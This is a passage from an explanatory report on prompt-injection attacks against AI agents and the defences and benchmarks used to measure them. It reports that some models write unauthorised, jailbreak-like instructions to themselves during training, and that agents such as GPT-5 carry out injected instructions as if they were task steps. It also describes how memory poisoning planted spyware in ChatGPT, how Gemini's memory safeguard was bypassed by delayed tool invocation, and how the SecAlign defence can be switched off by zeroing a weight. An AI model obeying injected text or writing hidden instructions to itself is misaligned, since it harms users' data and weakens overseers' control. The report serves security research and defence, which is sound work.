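| AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | 84.5% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 64.0% | 74.8% | 80.5% |
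| AgentDojo: attacked scenarios in which the attack succeeded | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | 61.7% | 45.6% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn: attacked scenarios in which the attack succeeded | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The two defences stopped about the same share of attacks, but RAISED kept the agent more useful. The gap in usefulness was widest on AgentDyn, as one would expect if SecAlign++ makes agents less likely to follow any guidance from tools. But SecAlign++ did slightly better than RAISED on three of five other tests of tool use, all without attacks. The loss of usefulness from preference training therefore depends on the task, and seems greatest when agents have to follow directions in what they read.

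All the attacks in these tests were fixed, so RAISED's 1% says little about how it would fare against adaptive ones.

### AdvSim2Real: training in a simulated web

Another project from October 2026, *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), lets the attacker learn during training, as OpenAI's GPT-Red does, and also changes the tasks as the agent improves. The researchers trained a small web agent with 4 billion parameters inside a simulator, a language model that predicts what page would appear after each click or entry. They can therefore create new tasks and hostile pages without building websites.

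Training has two stages. In the first, one model writes tasks, the agent attempts each task several times, and another model judges whether each attempt succeeded. If the agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the task writer earns a reward based on 1 − 2|p − ½|. This is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. It is zero when the agent never succeeds, and also when it always succeeds, because the agent then has nothing left to learn from the task.

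The second stage adds an attacker that can insert one notice into a page. The researchers first save runs in which the agent succeeded, then replay them up to a chosen step and insert the notice there. The attacker earns a reward only if the agent now fails, so it gets no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway. The agent then trains on a mix of new attacks, old attacks and ordinary tasks.

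Hashmi and colleagues measured the share of 150 form-filling tasks that the agent completed in the simulator:

| Condition | Before training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Attackers from the training, average of three | 48.1% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Kimi-K3, a much larger model that took no part in training | 23.0% | Not tested | 30.7% |

About two-thirds of the improvement against the training attackers came in the first stage, before the agent had seen any injection. A more competent agent is more likely to stay on task when attacked, so these figures measure both skill and resistance to injection. They also don't show how often the attacker achieved its goal, because an agent can fail a task without obeying the injected notice.

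Training also helped against Kimi-K3, but the trained agent still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks when Kimi-K3 attacked. The results are also uncertain because the simulator can show a value the agent never entered or remove a button the task needs. Hashmi and colleagues tested the first stage in a real browser, where the success rate rose from 25.6% to 44.4%, but they did not test resistance to attacks there.

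### What changes when anyone can download the model

Publishing Meta SecAlign let outsiders find faults its developers had missed. Dhouib and colleagues repeated its training on other models and discovered the unfinished tasks. Such checks are harder with a closed model. SecAlign's developers could not run the GCG attack against GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on its instruction hierarchy, because GCG needs the model's parameters.

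Attackers can also download Meta SecAlign and develop attacks on their own copy. Chen and colleagues call GCG's assumptions about the attacker "unrealistically strong", because the attacker must be able to see inside the model. That is fair for a closed model, but attackers can see inside their own copy of Meta SecAlign. Attackers would still need to know or guess much of the context in which a deployed agent will read their text.

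Meta also can't make people keep the defence switched on. The training leaves each of the model's original weight matrices W in place and adds a correction to it:

W_new = W + (α / r) × B × A

A and B are small matrices that the defensive training produced, r is their rank (32 in the 70B version), and α is a number that sets the strength of the correction. Training used α = 8, and anyone running the model can halve the correction by setting α to 4 or remove it by setting α to 0. Chen and colleagues present this as a feature because it lets deployers trade some security for usefulness without retraining. In their tests, however, lowering α raised the attack success rate and hardly changed usefulness.

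A deployer can also lose the protection by accident, because Meta SecAlign, like a model trained on OpenAI's hierarchy, relies on the harness to label untrusted text correctly. Chen and colleagues say it can't help when the agent itself has to work out which text to trust. Google can change its own products when it discovers a mistake or a new attack, but Meta can't change copies that other people run.

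Fine-tuning is another risk, because companies often train open-weight models further on their own data and might unintentionally weaken the defence. Chen and colleagues did not test for this. A few hours of training were enough to install the defence, so a similar amount of unrelated training might undo part of it. Dhouib and colleagues found that a short run of standard fine-tuning measurably changed a model's answers to harmless questions, but they did not test whether it erased an existing defence. Deployers who fine-tune a defended model should therefore repeat the injection tests afterwards.

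How often attacks succeed also depends on the model. Dhouib and colleagues found that, without any added defence, AgentDojo attacks succeeded in 39.5% of scenarios against Gemma 4 12B, 11.7% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and 5.8% against Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. Nemotron's rate may overstate its resistance, because it completed only about half of the ordinary tasks, and an agent that struggles with tools may also fail to do what an attacker wants.

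### Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall

Meta gives deployers design advice, such as its Rule of Two on the powers an agent should have, and software to run alongside a model. This software includes Prompt Guard, a classifier that checks text for injections and jailbreaks. The documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta also trained the larger one on attacks in languages other than English, while the smaller one catches slightly fewer attacks but needs less computing power. Both process at most 512 tokens at a time, so a deployer has to split longer documents.

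Prompt Guard 2 is one of three parts of LlamaFirewall, an open-source package. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe the package as a final layer of defence and say Meta uses it in production. The second part, which they call experimental, checks an agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed. The third looks for security flaws in code the agent writes. Deployers can add their own rules as text patterns or as instructions to a model. Chennabasappa told Help Net Security, in its article *LlamaFirewall*, that the package works with both open and closed models if developers can add security software to the system.

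*Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%. Nasr and colleagues list Meta's evaluation among those that reused a fixed set of known attacks, so this figure warrants the same caution as Meta SecAlign's low rates.

Dhouib and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested Prompt Guard 2 on its own. With Gemma 4 on AgentDojo, it lowered the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. A likely reason is that blocking a tool result removes the information the user needed along with the injection. The classifier had no effect on task completion when there were no attacks.

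Prompt Guard 2 also caught some kinds of attack much better than others. InjecAgent has a plain version of each attack and one with conspicuous wording that tries to override the agent's instructions. With Nemotron, it reduced the success rate of the conspicuous attacks from 33.7% to 0.2%, but the success rate of the plain attacks fell only from 26.7% to 24.7%.

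## Anthropic's published attack rates and outside tests

Anthropic keeps the parameters of its Claude models private, so outsiders can't examine its training as Dhouib and colleagues examined Meta's. But it publishes separate attack success rates for coding, computer use and browsing, and for the model with and without the safeguards around it. A public competition and a university group have also tested Claude alongside other developers' models.

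### Training and classifiers

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes training Claude with reinforcement learning on simulated web content that contains injections. Claude earns a reward when it identifies a malicious instruction and refuses to follow it, even if the instruction looks official or urgent. Human testers also keep attacking the browser agent because Anthropic finds that people consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

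Google reported how much its training reduced the success of attacks on Gemini. Anthropic's system cards compare one Claude model with the next, so they don't separate the effect of training from other changes between models.

The second part of the defence is a set of classifiers that scan all untrusted content entering the context. They look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a page. When a classifier flags something, it alerts the model, which still has to decide what to do.

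By July 2026 Anthropic was calling these classifiers probes. Researchers also use that word for detectors that read a model's internal activity, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says only that the probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Some products add "auto mode", which pairs the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In the email attack, a probe might flag the stranger's message before the agent acts on it. If the probe missed it, the second classifier could still block the forwarding.

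Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because they act at different points. If each missed 10% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But as with Google's layers, the same injection could get past both, for instance by making a plausible request, such as to send an invoice to an accountant.

### Results for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, covers attacks on agents in coding, computer use and browsing. In computer use, the agent works through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, and browsing with an attacker of its own.

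| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Success rate for one attempt, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Computer use | 200 | 17.8%, 9.7% | 78.6%, 57.1% |
| Browser | 10 | 0.49%, 0.08% | 2.83%, 0.77% |

The first two rows show results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. The browser row does not, because Anthropic tested the browser safeguards only with extended thinking off.

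No attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding, but more than a sixth of attempts succeeded in computer use. One reason may be the strength of the attacker. No attacks had succeeded against an earlier Claude model with extended thinking on the old computer-use test, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of the attacker, Shade. With the old version, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking was 0.29% for one attempt and 7.14% for 200. With the new version, the rates were 20.0% and 85.7%.

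Both tests used the same model. A developer that had kept the old test could have truthfully reported that fewer than one attempt in 300 succeeded. The coding result of zero may also depend on the test used.

Anthropic's new classifiers raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use than the ones they replaced, but the share of browser scenarios that attackers broke rose from 0.26% to 0.77%, or from one to three out of 389. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a product that reads many harmless pages for each hostile one, although three scenarios are too few for a precise comparison.

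### Results for Claude Opus 5

In July 2026 Anthropic reported results for four models on the same tests. The attacker made 200 attempts in each coding and computer-use scenario and ten in each browser scenario. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended thinking.

| Surface and safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
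|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, none | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | 0.09%, 5 of 40 | 0.41%, 11 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, none | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes | 5.11%, 8 of 14 | 1.46%, 4 of 14 | 0.46%, 3 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser, none | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |
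| Browser, auto mode | 0.08%, 1 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 was much more robust than Opus 4.8 on every surface. These figures don't show whether it was more robust than Opus 4.6, because the tests had changed. In the browser test, for instance, Anthropic had replaced the 389 earlier scenarios with 129 chosen so that the agent would always see the attack. Comparing the two cards directly would wrongly suggest that Claude had become several times easier to attack in a browser.

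The probes helped more on some surfaces than on others. In coding, they stopped about 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, but in computer use they stopped only about 28%. They made little difference to Mythos 5 in coding, where the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11 with the probes. The attacker ran separately with and without probes, so some of these changes are due to chance.

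Auto mode helped far more in the browser. Without it, attackers broke 81 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 71 against Mythos 5. With it, they broke one against Opus 4.8 and none against Mythos 5. This is good evidence that safeguards outside the model can make up for a weak model, at least against attacks that weren't designed to defeat those safeguards. Zero breaks in 129 scenarios is still compatible with attackers breaking about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The row marked "none" doesn't exactly match the protection that users of Claude Cowork, the product in the test, have, because Anthropic always runs the probes there.

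The attackers were also less adaptive than they might seem. Anthropic says Gray Swan optimised the coding attacker on earlier models and then transferred it to the new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says its browser attacks came from tests of Claude Opus 4.7. If the July browser attacks had the same origin, Opus 4.8 may have done badly partly because it resembled the model the attackers had studied.

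In other ways the attackers had an advantage. They trained on the same scenarios used in the coding test and could try 200 times without anyone noticing. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

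1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares this formula with published results. The last two rows come from a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic included in its July card.

| Test | Success rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
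| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates every time. The computer-use result for Opus 5 shows why. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all, and 0.54% of them, or 15, succeeded. All 15 successes came from one scenario, where the success rate was therefore 7.5%.

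Only one of the 14 scenarios, or 7.1%, broke. Each attempt on it had a 7.5% chance of success, so 200 attempts were almost certain to break it. The formula predicts that about two-thirds of the scenarios will break when it uses the average rate of 0.54%, because that assumes all 14 are equally weak.

The Opus 4.6 result has the same explanation. All the 200-attempt figures in that test are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that it also had 14 scenarios. If so, 78.6% means that the attacker broke 11 of them, some very easily, and never broke the other three. Those three weren't necessarily safe, because if each attempt had a 1.5% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 200 would fail.

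If attempts within each scenario are independent, applying the formula to the average success rate gives the highest possible share of scenarios broken, and differences between scenarios always lower the actual share. As the success rate per attempt rises, the chance of at least one success climbs steeply and then levels off near 100%. Further raising the success rate in a scenario that is already easy to attack therefore adds a lot to the average but almost nothing to the number of scenarios broken. An attacker who learns from failure could do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts would succeed more often than early ones, but in these tests the differences between scenarios had a larger effect.

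Rounding also matters when rates are very low. A reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the formula gives 2.2% to 3.7% for that range. Rounding could explain most of the gap between the predicted 3.0% and the reported 2.0% for Opus 5.

The US government's hijacking tests of January 2025, run by CAISI, fit the same pattern. The average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 repetitions, whereas the formula predicts nearly 100%. Some of the five malicious tasks must have been much harder to achieve than others.

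A deployer can't work out its own risk from either published figure, because the risk depends on which scenario its agent resembles. An attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts if the agent resembled the weak scenario in the Opus 5 test, but might still fail after 200 attempts if it resembled one of the other 13.

### A larger set of attacks

The Gray Swan benchmark measures how often an attacker succeeds within one, ten or 15 attempts. Gray Swan built it with the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers, using attacks that people had submitted in public competitions. The harms include data theft, deleted files and unintended payments. In July 2026 it had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic reported these success rates within 15 attempts:

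| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The three OpenAI models rank in the opposite order from OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, in which Luna resisted best and Sol worst. Two tests meant to measure resistance to indirect injection can therefore give different results even for which of a company's models is safest.

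By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On the new version, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 4.8% of the time, more than double the July figure. Anthropic reported rates of 1.0% for the new Fable 5.1, 6.5% for Fable 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most other models had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest in computer use, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools.

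The setup had changed too. Fable 5.1 has classifiers against misuse in biology and cyberattacks, and when one fires, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. About half of the coding runs switched models. Anthropic found that switching made no difference to resistance. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs after a switch and in four of 5,471 without one. However, with five successes in total, the comparison could have missed quite a large difference.

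These results support the claim that Claude resists the benchmark's attacks better than rival models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against injection, while the other companies' services may have had theirs switched on, so the comparison didn't favour Anthropic in that respect. But Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models, and nobody had developed them against Fable 5.1. Anthropic leaves out models that had been attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest. That is fair for ranking models, but someone attacking Fable 5.1 would tailor the attack to it, and these results don't measure how well it resists such attacks.

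In all three cards, Anthropic argues against relying on fixed attacks, citing Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the published defences they tried. A fixed benchmark is still useful for checking that a new model hasn't become weaker against known attacks, but it can't measure how hard it would be to find a new attack.

### The public competition

One of the competitions behind the benchmark, the public contest that CAISI described, comes closer to measuring that. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives its rules and full results. Participants shared $40,000 in prizes for attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered coding, computer use, and tools such as email and shopping. The organisers hid the models' names so that nobody could single out a company.

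In each scenario, the attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as a message, a file or a web page. The attacker could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to cause. The agent then had one turn to act. In one example, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attack makes the agent mark a notice about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

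That example also meets the competition's rule on concealment. Dziemian and colleagues reasoned that most users see only an agent's final answer, so an attack is more dangerous if the answer gives no hint of it. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. The attack counted only if it scored above 7 on every criterion.

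The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. That rate counts every attempt, but participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. As a share of submissions, the success rate would be 12.8%.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini in all 37. The open-weight models, which included Meta SecAlign, were generally less resistant than Claude and GPT. This is consistent with Nasr and colleagues' finding that Meta SecAlign was vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

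Because of the rule on concealment, these rates are lower than the rates at which agents carried out the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried it out in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those passed the check on the agent's final answer. The most robust models carried it out in 1% to 3% of attempts, and between 24% and 46% of those passed. A deployer worried about a stolen file would want the rates for the harmful action itself, because the theft does the same damage whether or not the agent's answer hides it.

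#### Reusing attacks that work

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5. They succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, down from 45% against its predecessor.

Attacks transferred easily from strong models to weak ones but not the other way. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost immune, which is one reason to treat a very low attack success rate with caution.

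The reruns also show that a low success rate per attempt can understate the danger. When the researchers repeated successful attacks against the Claude and GPT models that each had originally broken, at least half worked again. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to find a working attack, but could then reuse it with a good chance of success each time. Anthropic notes that one hostile email can go to a thousand inboxes. The reruns used the original scenario, so an attack would probably work less often in other people's inboxes, where the surrounding text is different.

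One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues took this as a sign of a general weakness in how models learn to follow instructions, and called for defences in the design of the whole system.

The competition was not fully independent of the companies it tested. Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design, and the paper's authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Gray Swan also gave each of these companies the attacks on that company's models. The companies could train on these attacks, so later models may do better on Gray Swan's benchmark partly because they have learned from similar ones. That would improve security, but the improvement might not extend to attackers who use different methods.

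Participants knew much more than most real attackers would, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. The organisers had also asked vendors to turn off their filters. However, participants could not spread an attack over several exchanges, an approach the researchers think may be more effective.

### INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 40 long tasks, such as fixing software or setting up a server. The test came from Vanderbilt University in October 2026 and involved no model developer. The agents worked by typing commands into an isolated computer. The researchers hid injections where the agents would come across them while working, including in file names, settings files and the output of the agents' own commands. The 56 attacks aimed to cause harms such as stolen passwords, corrupted data and the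 creation of administrator accounts.

The researchers recorded 41,824 attacked runs across 19 models, 26,220 of them with no added defence. In the undefended runs, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a model acting as judge, and 15.4% based on programs that checked for concrete evidence, such as a changed password file. The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

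Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. A spending limit cut many of its runs short, perhaps before the attack could take effect. The programs found evidence of success in 11.4% of its runs, more than three times the judge's figure. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was an old and fairly weak model that tended to miss successful attacks. Its agreement with human reviewers was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while a panel of three models scored 0.92.

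Both outside tests included Claude Haiku 4.5, and attacks on it succeeded 1.3% of the time in the competition and 8.4% in *INFUSE*. The two rates measure different things. The competition counted every draft that participants tried and required the attack to stay hidden, while *INFUSE* ran each fixed attack once through a long task and did not require concealment.

The same attack could also succeed with one harness and fail with another. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple harness and repeated them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102, or 22%, succeeded again. This gives some support to Anthropic's view that much depends on what surrounds the model, but the commercial harnesses caused only part of the drop. The researchers had run each combination only once in the simple harness, and some attacks would have failed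 there on a second try too, as many did when Dziemian and colleagues repeated theirs.

On a subset of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence. Explicit instructions to ignore injections cut this to 14.3%, while two general safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, cut it only to about 44%. The classifiers look for harmful conversation, which an instruction to edit a settings file may not resemble. The 14.3% figure may understate the risk, because the attacks tested did not adapt to the defence, and adaptive attackers have broken defences of this kind before.

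### Whether abler models resist better

Neither outside test showed a clear link between ability and resistance. Across the 13 models in the competition, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, the test of expert science questions, was −0.31. A correlation of −1 would mean that attack success fell perfectly in step with rising scores, and 0 would mean no relationship. With only 13 models, −0.31 could easily be chance. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar correlation of −0.28 using a different test of knowledge.

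Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted attacks better in the competition. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. The pattern doesn't hold for OpenAI's models in *INFUSE*, where attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

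GPT-5's failures suggest how a model's ability can help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in the task and carried it out along with the rest. It still completed 94.3% of the attacked tasks, so a user who checked the result would usually have found the work done.

More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent attacks either. In Anthropic's July tests without safeguards, extended thinking lowered the success rate of coding attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised the success rate of browser attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%.

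Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a strong model with a specific weakness, in this case to browser attacks. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external benchmark. A month later, browser attacks succeeded against it 29.7% of the time without safeguards, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic ranks below its Opus and Mythos models in capability. Deployers that move an agent to a more capable model should therefore repeat their injection tests on the surface the agent will use.

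## Memory poisoning in deployed assistants

Anthropic's published success rates are for attacks that take effect during the task in which the agent encounters them. But ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude keep notes about their users between conversations, so an attack may do nothing at first and cause harm weeks later.

### From a web page to a later action

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe this process with two equations. In the first conversation, the assistant updates its memory store M:

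M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

U is the user's request together with any attached or linked material, and W is the mechanism that decides what to save. In a later conversation, with a new request U′, the assistant produces an answer or action y:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

R selects the stored entries that seem relevant to the new request, and G is the model that responds.

The attacker controls only part of what the assistant reads, such as a web page. The attack works only if the assistant saves the attacker's claim to memory, retrieves it and acts on it.

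Suppose a user asks for a summary of a page, and the page leads the assistant to save a false memory that the user wants exported files uploaded to an outside address, which an attacker controls. A month later, the user asks the assistant to export a spreadsheet. The memory system retrieves the entry into the context, and the model uploads a copy to the attacker. By then, the context contains only the user's request and what looks like the assistant's own note about the user.

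Products differ in how they save and retrieve memories. In ChatGPT, the model saves entries with a memory tool, and every stored entry goes into the context. Other assistants use a separate program that reads conversations and picks out facts to save, often after the model has replied, which is too late to check the conversation as it happens. Many memory systems retrieve only the entries most similar to the new request. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this retrieval never checks whether an entry can be trusted, so a convincing false entry can rank as high as a genuine one.

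### Why checks on incoming text miss it

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a four-stage filter that screened everything an agent was about to save. The filter caught 83% of ordinary indirect injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words, but it refused none of 360 poisoned memories.

Dash and colleagues note that an agent saves a poisoned memory because it resembles a valid fact, a company policy or a record of past work. The memory need not contain an instruction that a filter could recognise.

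Saving information to memory can also remove the remaining evidence of an attack. An agent often writes a note in its own words, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how such a summary hides that the information came from an untrusted website. Searching the memory store for known attack text may not help either. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successfully written to memory if the attacker's meaning survives, even if none of the original wording does.

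An agent can corrupt its own memory by saving a mistaken inference, in which case there is no attacker to detect. Anthropic told NIST that this can happen during routine work such as summarising documents, and that attackers can use the same process.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had written unauthorised instructions to themselves during training, according to *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026). The models put these instructions in the summaries they used to continue long tasks after their context was cleared. OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one false instruction changed later behaviour. A filter on web pages and emails would not have caught the instructions, because the model wrote them itself.

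### ChatGPT: false facts, then spyware

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that outside content could write to ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default. His Embrace The Red blog post *ChatGPT* demonstrates this with a document from a connected cloud drive, an uploaded image and a web page. ChatGPT saved false facts about the user and repeated them in new conversations. Rehberger could also plant dozens of entries at once and make ChatGPT delete all the genuine ones.

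Planting memories through web pages was the hardest method. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from them, but Rehberger succeeded a few times and concluded that the protection probably depended on the model's behaviour. A fixed rule against saving memories after reading outside content would have stopped him.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that it was a security matter, because a stranger who can alter a user's stored profile has compromised the profile's integrity.

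In June he sent OpenAI a more damaging example, which he later published in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Instructions planted in memory made ChatGPT's Mac app send the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, in each new conversation. The app sent the data by loading images from an outside address, a method that Google blocks in Gemini. Rehberger had reported this method to OpenAI in April 2023. OpenAI blocked it in the web version that December, but later released the Mac and Android apps without the protection.

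OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the Mac app stopped the data theft but did not stop websites and documents from planting memories. Blocking data from leaving the app is a sensible first repair because it also protects against thefts that don't involve memory. But a false fact in memory can still mislead the user even if no data leaves the app.

### Gemini: a safeguard that the attack outlasted

When Rehberger tested Gemini's memory in late 2024, Google had already built a safeguard that generally stopped Gemini from using sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saves memories, while it was processing untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how he got around it. He asked Gemini to summarise a hostile document, and it saved nothing at that point. Later in the same conversation, it treated an ordinary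 reply from him as permission and saved a false nickname, a false age and an absurd belief.

The planted facts were deliberately silly, but an attacker could use the same weakness to store misinformation that would affect Gemini's later answers. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents includes an entry from February 2025, *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, though it told Rehberger that the product team might still fix the problem. It had not announced a fix when he published. When Gemini saved something, users could see a notice with a link to the full list of saved information.

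Google's rating is defensible as an average over all users, because the attack needed someone to open a hostile document and then keep chatting. Rehberger replied that the effect on an affected user could still be serious, and that getting someone to continue a conversation is probably not difficult. The same false entry would do more harm in an assistant that can send email or spend money than in one that only answers questions.

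### Links that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to write to assistants' memories. The companies were real businesses in fields that included health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft called the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning and compared it to the tricks that websites use to rise in search results.

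The links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive requests included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store.

Microsoft used hypothetical cases to illustrate the possible consequences. In one, a finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers and commits millions to the one it recommends, which was planted in its memory weeks earlier when the finance chief clicked something and forgot about it. In another, a parent asks whether a game is safe for an eight-year-old, and the assistant relies on the game's publisher for the answer. An assistant that trusts a whole site may also trust its comment section, where anyone can write.

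An instruction hierarchy offers little protection here, because these requests arrive as the user's own messages. The user clicked the button but may never have read the request.

Microsoft said it protects Copilot with filters for known attack patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, continuous monitoring, and a settings page where users can delete memories or turn memory off. It wrote that in multiple cases nobody could reproduce behaviour reported earlier. However, the attempts targeted several companies' assistants, and their effect varied by assistant. Microsoft counted attempts rather than saved memories, so its figures don't show how many people received skewed advice.

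A month later Anthropic told NIST that its account of memory poisoning and similar threats came from its own research and testing, not from observed incidents. Microsoft's evidence suggests that people had at least attempted memory poisoning outside the laboratory.

### MemoryTrap: poisoned notes in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes on the user's preferences and projects in files on the user's computer. Cisco found a vulnerability, which it named MemoryTrap, that let it replace those notes with its own. One of its researchers describes the discovery in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

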